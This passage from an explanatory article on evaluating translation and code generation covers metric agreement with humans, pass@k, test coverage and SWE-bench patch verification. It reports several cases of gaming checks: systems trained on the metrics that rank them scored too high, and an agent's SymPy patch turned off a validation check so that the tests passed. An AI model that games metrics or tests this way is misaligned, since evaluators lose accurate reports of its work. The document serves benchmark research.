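Translation has twenty years of such ratings, and learned metrics have done better there than anywhere else. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026) compares metrics with human preferences between translations from Spanish, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that a metric orders as people do minus the share it orders the other way. The average τ was 0.06 for BLEU, 0.19 for COMET and 0.33 for MetricX, even though neither learned metric was trained on rated Esperanto translations. A τ of 0.33 means agreement on about two pairs in three. When the data were pooled instead of averaged, only MetricX had a positive correlation, so the evidence for COMET is weaker.

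Learned metrics had also led the WMT comparisons in recent years, but the 2025 results were different. Lavie and colleagues compared dozens of metrics with human ratings in 14 language pairs that had reference translations. For single translations, they checked whether the metric and the raters ranked two translations of the same text in the same order, allowing ties. For whole systems, they used a similar measure that also accounts for how certain each ranking is. The last column excludes systems that their developers had probably tuned to score well on automatic metrics.

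| Metric | Single translations | Whole systems | Whole systems, without likely tuned ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF (overlap of character sequences) | 55.4% | 78.9% | 78.6% |
| BLEU | 54.3% | 77.0% | 76.9% |
| BERTScore | 55.3% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| COMET-22 | 53.9% | 70.9% | 77.0% |
| MetricX-25, with reference | 53.9% | 72.7% | 74.9% |
| Control metric that sees only the translation | 49.4% | 57.2% | 68.4% |

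BLEU beat both COMET-22 and MetricX-25 on both measures. Tuning explains much of the gap for whole systems, since COMET-22 drew level with BLEU once the tuned systems were excluded. Lavie and colleagues couldn't fully explain the rest, but they point out that the organisers had chosen unusually difficult texts, used whole paragraphs instead of sentences, and added many languages. Each of these choices makes the test less like the data a learned metric was trained on.

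On single translations, the control metric comes within 5 percentage points of COMET-22 and MetricX-25, even though it uses neither the source nor the reference and so cannot check whether a translation has the right meaning.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) found similarly low item-level agreement when it rescored 25,824 translations from WMT25 with three learned metrics that don't use a reference. MetricX-24 ordered pairs of translations as people did 58.3 per cent of the time, CometKiwi-XL 56.6 per cent and xCOMET-XL, a relative of COMET, 55.9 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

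Some of this disagreement comes from inconsistent human ratings, which no metric can match closely. In Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, the correlation between annotators who rated the same translations was only 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.28 for English to Japanese.

Averaging over many texts didn't make the rankings of whole systems much more reliable. It should have if the errors were all random, as in the first section's hypothetical example. When Kanojia and colleagues ranked 37 systems with the same three metrics, the average τ was between 0.12 and 0.29, which corresponds to ordering 56 to 65 per cent of the pairs of systems correctly. This may be partly because some systems were similar in quality, but it also suggests that the metrics consistently score some systems too high.

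A statistically significant lead on a metric is therefore weak evidence of a better system. Across WMT25, a lead of 0.87 BLEU points had an 80 per cent chance of being significant in a test on the BLEU scores themselves, but a lead needed to be 3.0 points to have the same chance of matching a significant difference in human ratings. For COMET-22, the two thresholds were 0.0041 and 0.017, about a fourfold difference.

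### What happens when developers optimise for a metric

Developers can also use a learned metric to improve a system. They can generate many translations of a text and keep the one with the highest score, which is called re-ranking, or use the score as a reward in training. Both methods can produce better translations, but they make the metric an unreliable measure of the improvement.

Suppose a system writes ten translations of every sentence, and a metric picks one. The quality of the candidates varies with a standard deviation σ<sub>q</sub> of 5 points, and the metric's errors are independent of quality and have a standard deviation σ<sub>e</sub> that is also 5. If both follow bell curves, the winning translation scores about 10.9 points above the average candidate. Its expected gain in quality is

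$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2} \times 10.9 \approx 5.4$$

The other half of the apparent gain is error, because a translation is more likely to be selected if the metric overrates it. Suppose a rival system doesn't re-rank and is truly 7 points better than the first system's average candidate. The rival would still be better than the first system's re-ranked output by about 1.6 points, but its metric score would be almost 4 points lower. A larger test set doesn't fix this because the error is systematic.

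Training on a learned metric carries the same risk as tuning a system to BLEU. Evaluating with a second metric helps only if its errors differ from the first metric's, and metrics trained on the same WMT ratings may well have the same errors.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) presented a provisional ranking based on automatic scores and warned that it might favour systems that re-rank their outputs. The WMT25 organisers had combined three learned metrics with two model judges to reduce this bias, but they noted that learned metrics often agree closely with one another and that developers may have optimised for the judges too. They announced that human evaluation would supersede the ranking.

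The human ratings changed the order considerably. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for every human-evaluated language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Its developers had trained it with rewards from a model judge and from a larger version of xCOMET, one of the metrics in the ranking. Human raters put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs. For English to Icelandic, they gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 63.2 points out of 100 and Gemini 77.6. The automatic ranking had placed Shy-hunyuan-MT too high, but it was still a good system for its size and the best of the small open systems in 10 pairs.

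Human evaluation didn't remove the bias entirely. The organisers could afford to have people rate only about 18 systems per language pair, and they used the automatic ranking to choose them. For the systems left out, the automatic rank became the official result.

### Fluent text in the wrong language

The automatic ranking's largest error at WMT25 was in translation from English to Egyptian Arabic. It put Shy-hunyuan-MT first and GPT-4.1 well behind, but human raters gave 3.2 points out of 100 to Shy-hunyuan-MT and 77.0 to GPT-4.1. All three learned metrics had scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher, while both language models used as judges had rated GPT-4.1 higher. The error probably occurred because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and books, instead of the Egyptian dialect.

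Metric tuning can't be the whole explanation. Automatic metrics ranked an anonymous commercial translation service slightly above GPT-4.1, but human raters gave it 1.7 points, and Lavie and colleagues consider this kind of system unlikely to be tuned to the metrics. Some metrics, such as CometKiwi, compare a translation with its source but get no information about which language the user asked for. Juraska and colleagues added the names of both languages to MetricX-25's input, partly to help it handle dialects. It still did badly when Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics detect disastrous translations, those with a human score below 10. On Egyptian Arabic, MetricX-25 achieved an F1 of 77 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for a second human rater and 76 per cent for a control metric that didn't use the translation at all.

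Re-ranking makes such errors more likely, because one fluent candidate in the wrong language can outrank several correct ones. Kanojia and colleagues encountered this problem when building substitute references for WMT 2026. They had seven models produce up to 26 translations of each of 3,277 documents, then chose the translation of each document with the best combined rank on MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Of the 198 that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and of the 198 that should have been in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian.

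The team then selected translations by their MetricX-24 score, with a penalty for any candidate the program flagged. After this change, no flagged candidates won, and the average metric score barely worsened. But the program sometimes misidentified Indonesian as Malay, so some correct Indonesian translations were also penalized.

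## Why is code judged by running it?

Overlap metrics and learned metrics can score both programs and prose. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) reported that BLEU was still the most popular way to evaluate generated code. Researchers now usually run the code instead. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a synthesis of earlier studies, found that those studies most often measured functional correctness, or whether a program does what the task asks.

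### Three median functions

Suppose the reference for the median task is this Python function:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return s[n // 2]
    return (s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

One model writes a near copy, in which the last line has `s[n // 2 + 1]` instead of `s[n // 2 - 1]`. Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so the middle items of the sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4 are numbers 1 and 2. The near copy averages numbers 2 and 3 instead and returns 3.5, when the median is 2.5. Another model calls the ready-made routine in Python's standard library:

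```python
import statistics
def median(values):
    return statistics.median(values)
```

| Function | Median of 3, 1, 2 | Median of 4, 1, 3, 2 | Bigram BLEU | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy | 2 (right) | 3.5 (wrong) | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Library version | 2 (right) | 2.5 (right) | 0.03 | 0.24 |

For these scores, each name, number and symbol counts as one token. The near copy, which has the bug, matches 51 of the reference's 52 tokens. The library version has only 15 tokens, 8 of which match, and BLEU's brevity penalty lowers its score further. Any cut-off that accepts the library version also accepts the near copy. The missing "not" caused the same problem in the medicine example, but in a program almost any token can determine whether the result is correct.

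### Syntax trees, data flow and embeddings

Ren and colleagues designed CodeBLEU to take account of a program's structure. It is a weighted average of four scores, and with equal weights

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\text{BLEU} + \text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + \text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + \text{Match}_{\text{df}}\right)$$

BLEU<sub>weight</sub> counts single tokens and gives keywords such as "return" five times the weight of other tokens. Match<sub>ast</sub> uses the abstract syntax tree, which shows how the parts of a program fit inside one another. In the reference, for example, the function contains an "if" statement, which contains a comparison. Match<sub>ast</sub> removes the tree's leaves, such as variable names, and calculates the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the output. Match<sub>df</sub> calculates the same kind of share for data flow, the links that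 show which variables each value comes from. It renames the variables by order of appearance, so this score doesn't drop if the output calls a list "values" instead of "xs".

Data flow catches some bugs that the other parts miss. Ren and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the variable y but returns x. Its BLEU score is 95 out of 100 and its syntax tree matches perfectly, but the returned value comes from the wrong variable.

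CodeBLEU doesn't catch the bug in the median function. Changing a minus to a plus doesn't affect the syntax tree, which is compared without its leaves, or the data flow, which tracks where each value comes from, so the near copy still scores about 0.98. The version that calls a library function gets little credit from any of CodeBLEU's four parts, because most of the reference's subtrees and data-flow links have no counterpart in a single function call.

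*CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) compares embeddings of the two programs' tokens, as BERTScore does for prose. Its neural network also takes the task description as input, so the embeddings reflect what the code is for, but the metric leaves out the description and most punctuation when it matches tokens. It can treat `math.sqrt(x)` and `x ** 0.5` as related, although they share only the "x". But it still tries to match each token to one in a particular reference, so a correct program that uses a different approach has few good matches, while the near copy has one for almost every token.

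### Do the scores track working code?

The original evidence for CodeBLEU was limited. Ren and colleagues had ten programmers rate outputs from 1 to 5 and compared each system's average rating with its metric scores. For writing Java functions from descriptions, the correlation was 0.977 for CodeBLEU and 0.967 for BLEU, but there were only four systems. For fixing bugs in Java functions, the weakest system scored 90 out of 100 on BLEU and 81 on CodeBLEU, yet only 3 per cent of its outputs matched the correct fix exactly, and the programmers gave it an average of 1.4. A buggy function and its repaired version are nearly the same text, so a system can score well on similarity without fixing anything.

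In 2021 Chen and colleagues compared BLEU scores with unit test results on HumanEval, their benchmark of 164 small Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They wrote the problems by hand because their model, Codex, had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing problems. For four randomly chosen problems, the BLEU scores of Codex's passing and failing programs overlapped heavily, and failing programs often scored higher than passing ones.

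Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, used programmers' ratings as the standard instead. Programmers rated the helpfulness of five models' answers to 472 short Python tasks from the question site Stack Overflow, on a scale of 0 to 100. Codex averaged 60 and the next best model 40, but their BLEU scores were 33.0 and 33.1. Codex scored clearly higher on CodeBLEU, but that metric couldn't reliably separate three of the other models, whose human ratings ranged from 27 to 40.

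Five models make only ten pairs, so the team created more by replacing up to 30 per cent of a model's answers with better or worse ones. Across all pairs, BLEU disagreed with the programmers about 18 per cent of the time and CodeBLEU 17 per cent. ChrF, which has no code-specific features, disagreed only 8 per cent of the time. When two models were less than 5 points apart, no metric could identify the better one with 95 per cent reliability.

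Averaging similarity scores can also hide which model is more useful. One task asked for code to join the strings "a", "b" and "c", and a weak model answered `set(['a','b','b'])`, which is useless but has a BLEU score of 48. Evtikhiev and colleagues point out that a model that always writes code like this would average about the same as one whose answers are perfect half the time and worthless the other half, though most users would prefer the second model.

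CodeBERTScore's results depend on how researchers group the outputs. Zhou and colleagues compared only programs written for the same HumanEval problem. In Python, CodeBERTScore had a Kendall's τ of 0.42 with test results and BLEU had 0.39, so both ranked a passing program above a failing one roughly 70 per cent of the time. The difference was larger in C++, where CodeBERTScore had 0.33 and BLEU had 0.11.

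*On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) tested the outputs of ten models on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The correlation with passing the tests was 0.16 for CodeBERTScore, 0.10 for BERTScore and 0.19 for edit similarity, a simple formula based on how many single-character changes would turn the output into the reference. Naik seems to have pooled the outputs for all problems, which would lower the correlations if some problems have higher typical scores than others. But the averages for whole models were also misleading. On MBPP, WizardCoder-13B solved 1 per cent of the problems and CodeGemma-7B solved 49 per cent, yet both had a CodeBERTScore of 0.75.

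Evidence from newer models is similar. In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write Java programs that run several threads, or streams of instructions, at once. GPT-5 solved 77 per cent of the 115 problems on the first attempt, with an average CodeBLEU of 0.58. Zephyr-7B solved 3 per cent and scored 0.53, while WizardCoder-33B solved 42 per cent and scored 0.46. *PCEval* (2026) tested code for Arduino circuit boards in a simulator. On one task, GPT-4.1's working programs averaged 0.53 on CodeBLEU and its failing ones 0.52. Wrong pin numbers could explain the small difference, since they stop the device from working but barely change the text.

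Researchers still develop similarity metrics for code, but they often judge those metrics by how well they agree with test results. *MATCH* (2025), for example, introduced a learned metric and validated it partly on HumanEval's tests.

### What running the code gets right

A test suite checks what a program does, regardless of how it is written. The library version passes because it returns 2 and 2.5, and it would still pass with different variable names or a different sorting method. Someone has to work out the expected answers, but the same answers can be used to test every correct implementation.

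A test result is also easy to check. If the near copy fails, the test report can show that the input 4, 1, 3, 2 produced 3.5 when the test expected 2.5, and anyone can rerun the program on that input to confirm it. A BLEU score of 0.97 doesn't show where the error is or whether there is one.

Test results are repeatable only if the program behaves the same way each time. A program that uses random numbers, the clock or the internet may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. Programs with several threads are particularly hard to test, because the computer can interleave the threads in many orders and a bug may appear in only a few of them. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced unit tests with a model checker, a tool that systematically explores these orders up to a set limit.

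A program normally has to pass every test to count as correct, so the share of tests passed can make partly working code look nearly finished. A tiny sample in *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this. The researchers ran a coding agent, a model that edits files and uses tools in a loop, on five real bug reports. On average its changes passed 80 per cent of the tests, but it fully resolved only one of the five problems.

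### How to estimate pass@k

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a working function on one attempt and a broken one on the next. Let p be the probability that one sample passes all the tests. If the samples are independent, the probability that k samples all fail is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The evaluator doesn't know p, so Chen and colleagues draw n samples, where n is larger than k, and count how many pass, c. Drawing only k samples and recording whether any of them passes would give just a 0 or a 1 for each problem, which is a very noisy estimate.

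Now imagine choosing k of these n samples at random. The number of possible selections is the binomial coefficient "n choose k". Since n − c samples failed, "n − c choose k" of the selections contain only failures. The share of selections with at least one passing program is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If fewer than k samples failed, every selection of k samples contains a success and the estimate is 1. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all its problems.

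This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated evaluations. Any selection of k samples consists of k independent attempts, so it contains a passing program with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the estimator averages over all such selections, so its expected value is that same probability.

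Suppose a model writes 10 median functions and 3 pass. For k = 1, the estimate is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30, which is just the share that passed. For k = 5, there are 252 possible selections, and 21 contain only failures:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{7}{5}}{\binom{10}{5}} = 1 - \frac{21}{252} \approx 0.92$$

Putting the observed pass rate of 0.3 into the first formula instead gives 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.83, but this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average. For example, if p is 0.5, the true pass@2 is 0.75. With two samples, there is a 25 per cent chance that neither passes, a 50 per cent chance that one does and a 25 per cent chance that both do. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which average 0.625 when weighted by their probabilities. Chen and colleagues' estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, which average to the true value of 0.75.

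They drew 200 samples per problem and reported values of k up to 100. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that one batch of samples is enough for every value of k.

The formula works only if n counts independent attempts at the whole task. Jiang and colleagues warn against using the number of unit tests instead. If a single program passes 4 of 10 tests, this mistake gives a "pass@5" of 0.98, even though the only program failed. Passing 2 of 5 tests gives a perfect 1. They say current benchmarks make this mistake, but their evidence comes mainly from simulated results in their own framework, so it is unclear how common the mistake is.

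### Why pass@5 can mislead a user

A pass@5 of 0.92 means that a user who asks for five median functions will probably receive at least one that works, but they still have to find it. Without tests or some other way to tell which ones work, someone who picks one at random gets a working function only 30 per cent of the time, the same as when asking for just one.

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best of k samples. In their experiments, Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, solved 37.7 per cent of HumanEval problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, using the tests to choose raised this to 77.5 per cent, while choosing the sample whose tokens had the highest average probability under the model raised it to only 44.5 per cent. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with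 Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the difference between pass@k and the success rate after selection. This gap is zero only if the selection method always finds a correct answer when there is one.

The choice of k can also change which model looks better. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 68 per cent of the problems on the first attempt and GPT-4o solved 60 per cent. With three attempts, GPT-4o solved 83 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 79 per cent. A model gains more from extra attempts if its answers vary more, because repeating the same mistake three times doesn't help. Chen and colleagues found that the best randomness setting was much higher for pass@100 than for pass@1. *What Broke & Why* adds that further training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, by making a model stick to its most common approach.

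Pass@5 is a fair measure for a programmer who has a good test suite and can run all five functions through it. It can also show that a model can solve a problem at all. But pass@1 is the better measure for someone who will see one answer and use it.

### Code that fails its tests but saves work

Even pass@1 gives no credit to a program that is almost right. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues asked 49 professional programmers whether such code was useful (*Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, preprint 2022, conference paper 2023). Each programmer saw 12 HumanEval problems, each with a reference solution and a function written by one of five models. They rated the function's accuracy, its usefulness as a starting point and the work needed to fix it. The analysis covered 46 of the programmers and 290 functions.

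Passing the tests was a good sign of usefulness. Only 2 of the 77 passing functions got an average rating below "somewhat useful". But 90 of the 213 failing functions, or 42 per cent, were also rated at least somewhat useful. Usefulness ratings correlated more strongly with ratings of how little work the function needed (0.94) than with accuracy ratings (0.87). In one example from Dibia and colleagues, a function for counting even and odd digits failed its tests, but adding a call to Python's absolute-value function fixed it.

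The 42 per cent isn't an estimate for failing code in general, because the team deliberately included many problems where test results and edit similarity disagreed. The participants could also see a correct solution next to the model's, which makes a bug much easier to find. A programmer who doesn't know that the near copy of the median function is wrong won't correct it, even though the fix takes only a few seconds.

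Dibia and colleagues proposed a combined metric that gives full marks to a passing function and partial credit to a failing one:

$$\text{Combined} = \min(1,\ \text{Pass} + \text{edit similarity})$$

Passing is scored as 1 or 0. The combined metric had a correlation of 0.70 with the usefulness ratings, compared with 0.61 for passing alone and 0.48 for edit similarity alone. This gain is worthwhile for a tool that suggests code to a programmer who will check and edit it. The metric is much less suitable for code that nobody will check. It gives the library version of the median function 1 because that version is correct, and the near copy 0.99 because it is one character away from the reference.

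### What execution needs

Running code requires an environment with the right version of the programming language and any libraries or data the code uses. Problems with the environment can look like errors in the model's code. Huang and colleagues counted a program as wrong if the model checker stopped early, and some of these failures came from limitations of the Java version or the evaluation set-up. The environment should also be isolated, since generated code may do accidental or deliberate damage. Chen and colleagues ran theirs in a sandbox that restricted access to the host computer and the network. Setting up such an environment for a large project can take a lot of work.

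Judging code by running it also requires a specification, a statement of what the program should do. The median task, for example, doesn't specify how to handle an empty list. The reference and the library version raise different kinds of error in that case, so a test that accepts only one kind would reject a reasonable program.

Finally, someone has to write tests from the specification. Evtikhiev and colleagues expected similarity metrics to stay in use because every new language or type of task needs its own tests. They also noted that tests can't distinguish between two weak models if neither passes any.

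## How do wrong programs pass unit tests?

A test suite checks a program on a fixed set of inputs, and most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could test. For example, there are 10 billion lists of five whole numbers between 0 and 99. A computer that runs a million tests a second could test a median function on all of them in under three hours, but testing it on every list of ten such numbers would take about 3 million years.

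A test suite that leaves out even one input will accept some wrong program, such as one that is correct on every other input. Few people or models would write such a program by accident, so in practice a suite's usefulness depends on whether it includes inputs on which common mistakes lead to wrong answers.

### Coverage and mutation testing

Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes at the program's decision points that occur during the tests. For example, an "if" condition has two possible outcomes, true and false.

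This five-line median function has a bug:

```python
def median(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    if n % 2 == 0:
        xs = sorted(xs)
    return (xs[(n - 1) // 2] + xs[n // 2]) / 2
```

The last line correctly averages the two middle items, which are the same item when the length is odd. But the function sorts the list only if its length is even.

A test with the list 4, 1, 3, 2 runs all five lines and gets the right answer, 2.5. Line coverage is therefore 100 per cent, but the test misses the bug. Branch coverage is only 50 per cent, because the condition was never false. Adding a test with 1, 2, 3 raises branch coverage to 100 per cent, but the function still passes because that list is already in order. The bug shows up only with an odd-length list whose middle item isn't the median, such as 3, 1, 2, for which the function returns 1 instead of 2.

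Coverage also doesn't measure what the tests check. A test that only confirms that the function returns a number adds as much coverage as one that checks whether the number is correct.

Mutation testing is a more direct measure. The tester makes slightly altered copies, called mutants, of a correct program and runs the suite on each. A test "kills" a mutant if the mutant fails it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills. The table shows the results of the same two tests on four mutants of a correct version of the function, one that always sorts.

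| Mutant | 4, 1, 3, 2 (median 2.5) | 1, 2, 3 (median 2) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sorts | 2 | 2 | Killed |
| Has n + 1 instead of n − 1 | 3 | 2.5 | Killed |
| Sorts only lists of even length | 2.5 | 2 | Survives |
| Sorts from high to low | 2.5 | 2 | Survives |

The third mutant is the bug from before, and it survives because the tests lack a list like 3, 1, 2. The fourth is still a correct program, because the middle of a list is the same in either direction. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and try to exclude it from the score, which can take human judgement. With it excluded, the mutation score is two out of three, and adding 3, 1, 2 to the tests raises the score to three out of three.

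Even a perfect mutation score shows only that a test suite catches the faults somebody planted. Shi, Luo and colleagues point out in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) that a suite could have 80 per cent branch coverage and a 90 per cent mutation score without ever trying a missing value as input. They also cite an earlier study in which both measures tracked fault detection only under restricted conditions.

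### What share of passing programs are wrong?

Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If a model writes 100 programs and 50 are correct, 55 pass, and 5 of those 55 (9 per cent) are wrong. If only 10 are correct, 19 pass, and 9 of those 19 (47 per cent) are wrong. In general, if π is the share of programs that are correct and α is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, then

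$$\text{share of passes that are wrong} = \frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

A pass is therefore weaker evidence that a program is correct when the model usually gets the problem wrong, even if the tests are just as strict. Wrong programs that pass also inflate the scores of weak models most. In the example, the better model's score rises from 50 to 55 per cent, while the weaker model's nearly doubles, from 10 to 19 per cent.

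Making many attempts at each problem and keeping a program that passes makes this worse. Suppose a model always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half, so extra attempts can't add correct solutions. If each wrong program has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, then with one attempt per problem, 9 per cent of the passing programs are wrong, as before. With ten attempts, the chance that at least one wrong program passes on a problem the model can't solve is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65 per cent. Keeping one passing program per problem then gives programs for 83 per cent of the problems, and 39 per cent of those programs are wrong.

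The increase would normally be smaller, because a model's attempts at the same problem often share a bug and so pass or fail together. But imperfect tests still inflate any pass@k score based on them, and the inflation tends to grow with k.

### Stricter tests for short problems

HumanEval has fewer than eight tests per problem on average. In 2023 the EvalPlus project increased the number about 80-fold by making small changes to existing inputs and running a reference solution to get the right answers. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that pass rates on HumanEval and MBPP fell by 15 to 20 per cent. Some models also changed rank.

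Newer benchmarks have more tests, but wrong programs still pass them. LiveCodeBench is a benchmark of programming contest problems, and a language model helped to generate many of its test inputs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, took model-written programs that had passed its tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming practice site with its own private tests. LeetCode found errors in 20 per cent of the solutions to medium problems and 40 per cent of the solutions to hard ones. By the arithmetic above, the figure should be higher for hard problems, because fewer of the programs written for them are correct. The tests for hard problems may also be weaker, and these two figures aren't enough to separate the explanations.

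### How many tests are enough?

If each test had an independent chance p of exposing a bug, n tests would expose it with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which gets as close to 1 as anyone likes. With p at 5 per cent, 100 tests would find the bug 99 per cent of the time. But tests from the same source tend to catch and miss the same bugs. Ma and colleagues account for this by replacing n with an effective number of tests, where ρ is the average correlation between the tests' results:

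$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of tests never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n becomes. If ρ is 0.05, that limit is 20. A hundred tests are then equivalent to about 17 independent ones and find the bug 58 per cent of the time, and an unlimited number would find it only 64 per cent of the time. The formula is approximate, but Ma and colleagues saw detection rates level off in much this way when they ran growing numbers of random tests on wrong programs from contests. With the median function, for example, a generator that only produces lists in increasing order will never expose a missing sort, no matter how many it produces.

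Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, approach the question from the other side, by starting with a collection of known wrong programs. They make a table with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test, and write 1 where the program fails. For three wrong median functions, it might look like this:

| Wrong program | 3, 1, 2 | 5, 9, 7 | 4, 1, 3, 2 |
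|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts only lists of even length | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Averages the wrong two items in lists of even length | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Never sorts | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns are identical, so the list 5, 9, 7 catches no additional wrong programs. In linear algebra terms, the table has rank 2, which means that two suitably chosen columns are enough to build all the others by adding and subtracting. A program with a 0 in both of those columns has a 0 in every column, so no other test in the table can catch a program that these two miss. The rank is therefore an upper limit on the number of tests needed to catch every wrong program in the table.

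For the contest problems that Luo and colleagues collected, the rank was mostly below 20 and sometimes close to 30. A few dozen well-chosen tests can therefore replace a much larger suite. But choosing them requires starting with a large suite and many wrong programs, and the result doesn't extend to bugs that none of those programs contain. Luo and colleagues found signs of such gaps in the official contest tests. Some programs whose only failures on those tests were wrong answers crashed or ran out of time on newly generated ones.

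Catching most wrong programs is much easier than catching all of them. Ma and colleagues developed a method that first analyses people's correct and failed solutions, then generates tests. The tests caught 91 per cent of wrong programs, but caught every known wrong program for only 33 per cent of the problems.

### Wrong patches in real projects

In a large project, a change to one function can break another that depends on it, so the tests have much more to cover. SWE-bench gives an agent a problem report (an issue) from an open-source Python project and uses the developers' own tests to judge its code change (a patch). SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked. The usual measure in this field is the percentage of issues resolved, as judged by tests. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025) found it in 76 per cent of the papers they surveyed in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution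 with Large Language Models*.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) rechecked the accepted patches of three agents that had each resolved between 53 and 62 per cent of the Verified tasks. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang and colleagues instead ran all the project's test files, which takes more computing time but requires no new tests. They ignored tests that gave inconsistent results or only checked coding style. On average, 7.8 per cent of the accepted patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

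They then used differential testing to look for errors that the developers' tests miss. Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and compares the results, so nobody has to work out the right answer in advance. A language model tried to write tests that would pass with only one of two patches, the agent's or the developers' reference patch. It succeeded for 29.6 per cent of the accepted patches.

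One of these patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. Under a certain setting, SymPy rejected ordinary points on a plane with an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch turned off the check under that setting. Ordinary points then worked and the tests passed, but the library also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

A difference in behaviour isn't always an error, because an issue can leave some behaviour unspecified. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the patches that behaved differently and judged 22 to be definitely wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Extrapolating from the 22, they estimated that about 11 per cent of all accepted patches were wrong and that this inflated the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. The true figure could be higher, because some of the undecided patches may also be wrong. Wang and colleagues didn't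 show that 29.6 per cent of patches were incorrect, although Li and colleagues cite the figure that way.

Li and colleagues applied mutation testing to the benchmark. Their tool, PROBE, alters the reference patch and keeps the versions that pass every test, except those a language model judges equivalent to the original. It found at least one such patch for 385 of the 500 tasks (77 per cent). Mechanical rules, such as swapping "and" for "or", produced them for only 50 tasks, while a language model asked to write plausible but slightly wrong patches produced them for 380.

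The 77 per cent is the share of tasks whose tests have a gap, but an agent's patch may not contain an error that those tests would miss. Li and colleagues examined a sample of these tasks. The most common gap, in 56 per cent of cases, was that the tests tried too few inputs. For example, the tests for a fix to scikit-learn, a machine learning library, used only numbers that give the same result whether they are rounded or cut off at the decimal point. In another 20 per cent the tests never ran part of the patch, and in 17 per cent they ran the code but checked the result too loosely. PROBE then generated new tests for 211 tasks, and adding them lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 points.

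### How SWE-ABS strengthens the tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method that combines coverage with mutation. A language model first writes extra tests from the issue, the reference patch and the original tests. It then rewrites any test that depends on incidental details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.

Program slicing then finds the lines that affect the changed lines or depend on them. If a patch changed the sorting line in the five-line median function, the slice would also include the condition above it and the return line below it. A coverage tool records which of these lines the tests run, and the model writes more tests for the lines they miss.

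In the last, adversarial stage, a language model writes patches that pass the original tests but contain a subtle error. Three models vote on whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch. The model then adds a test to reject any wrong patch that the new tests accept, and loosens any test that rejects a patch equivalent to the reference.

Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 top-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified, and 2,184 of the patches (20 per cent) failed. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average and every agent's rank changed, although the old and new rankings still correlated at 0.82. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, and it dropped to fifth place.

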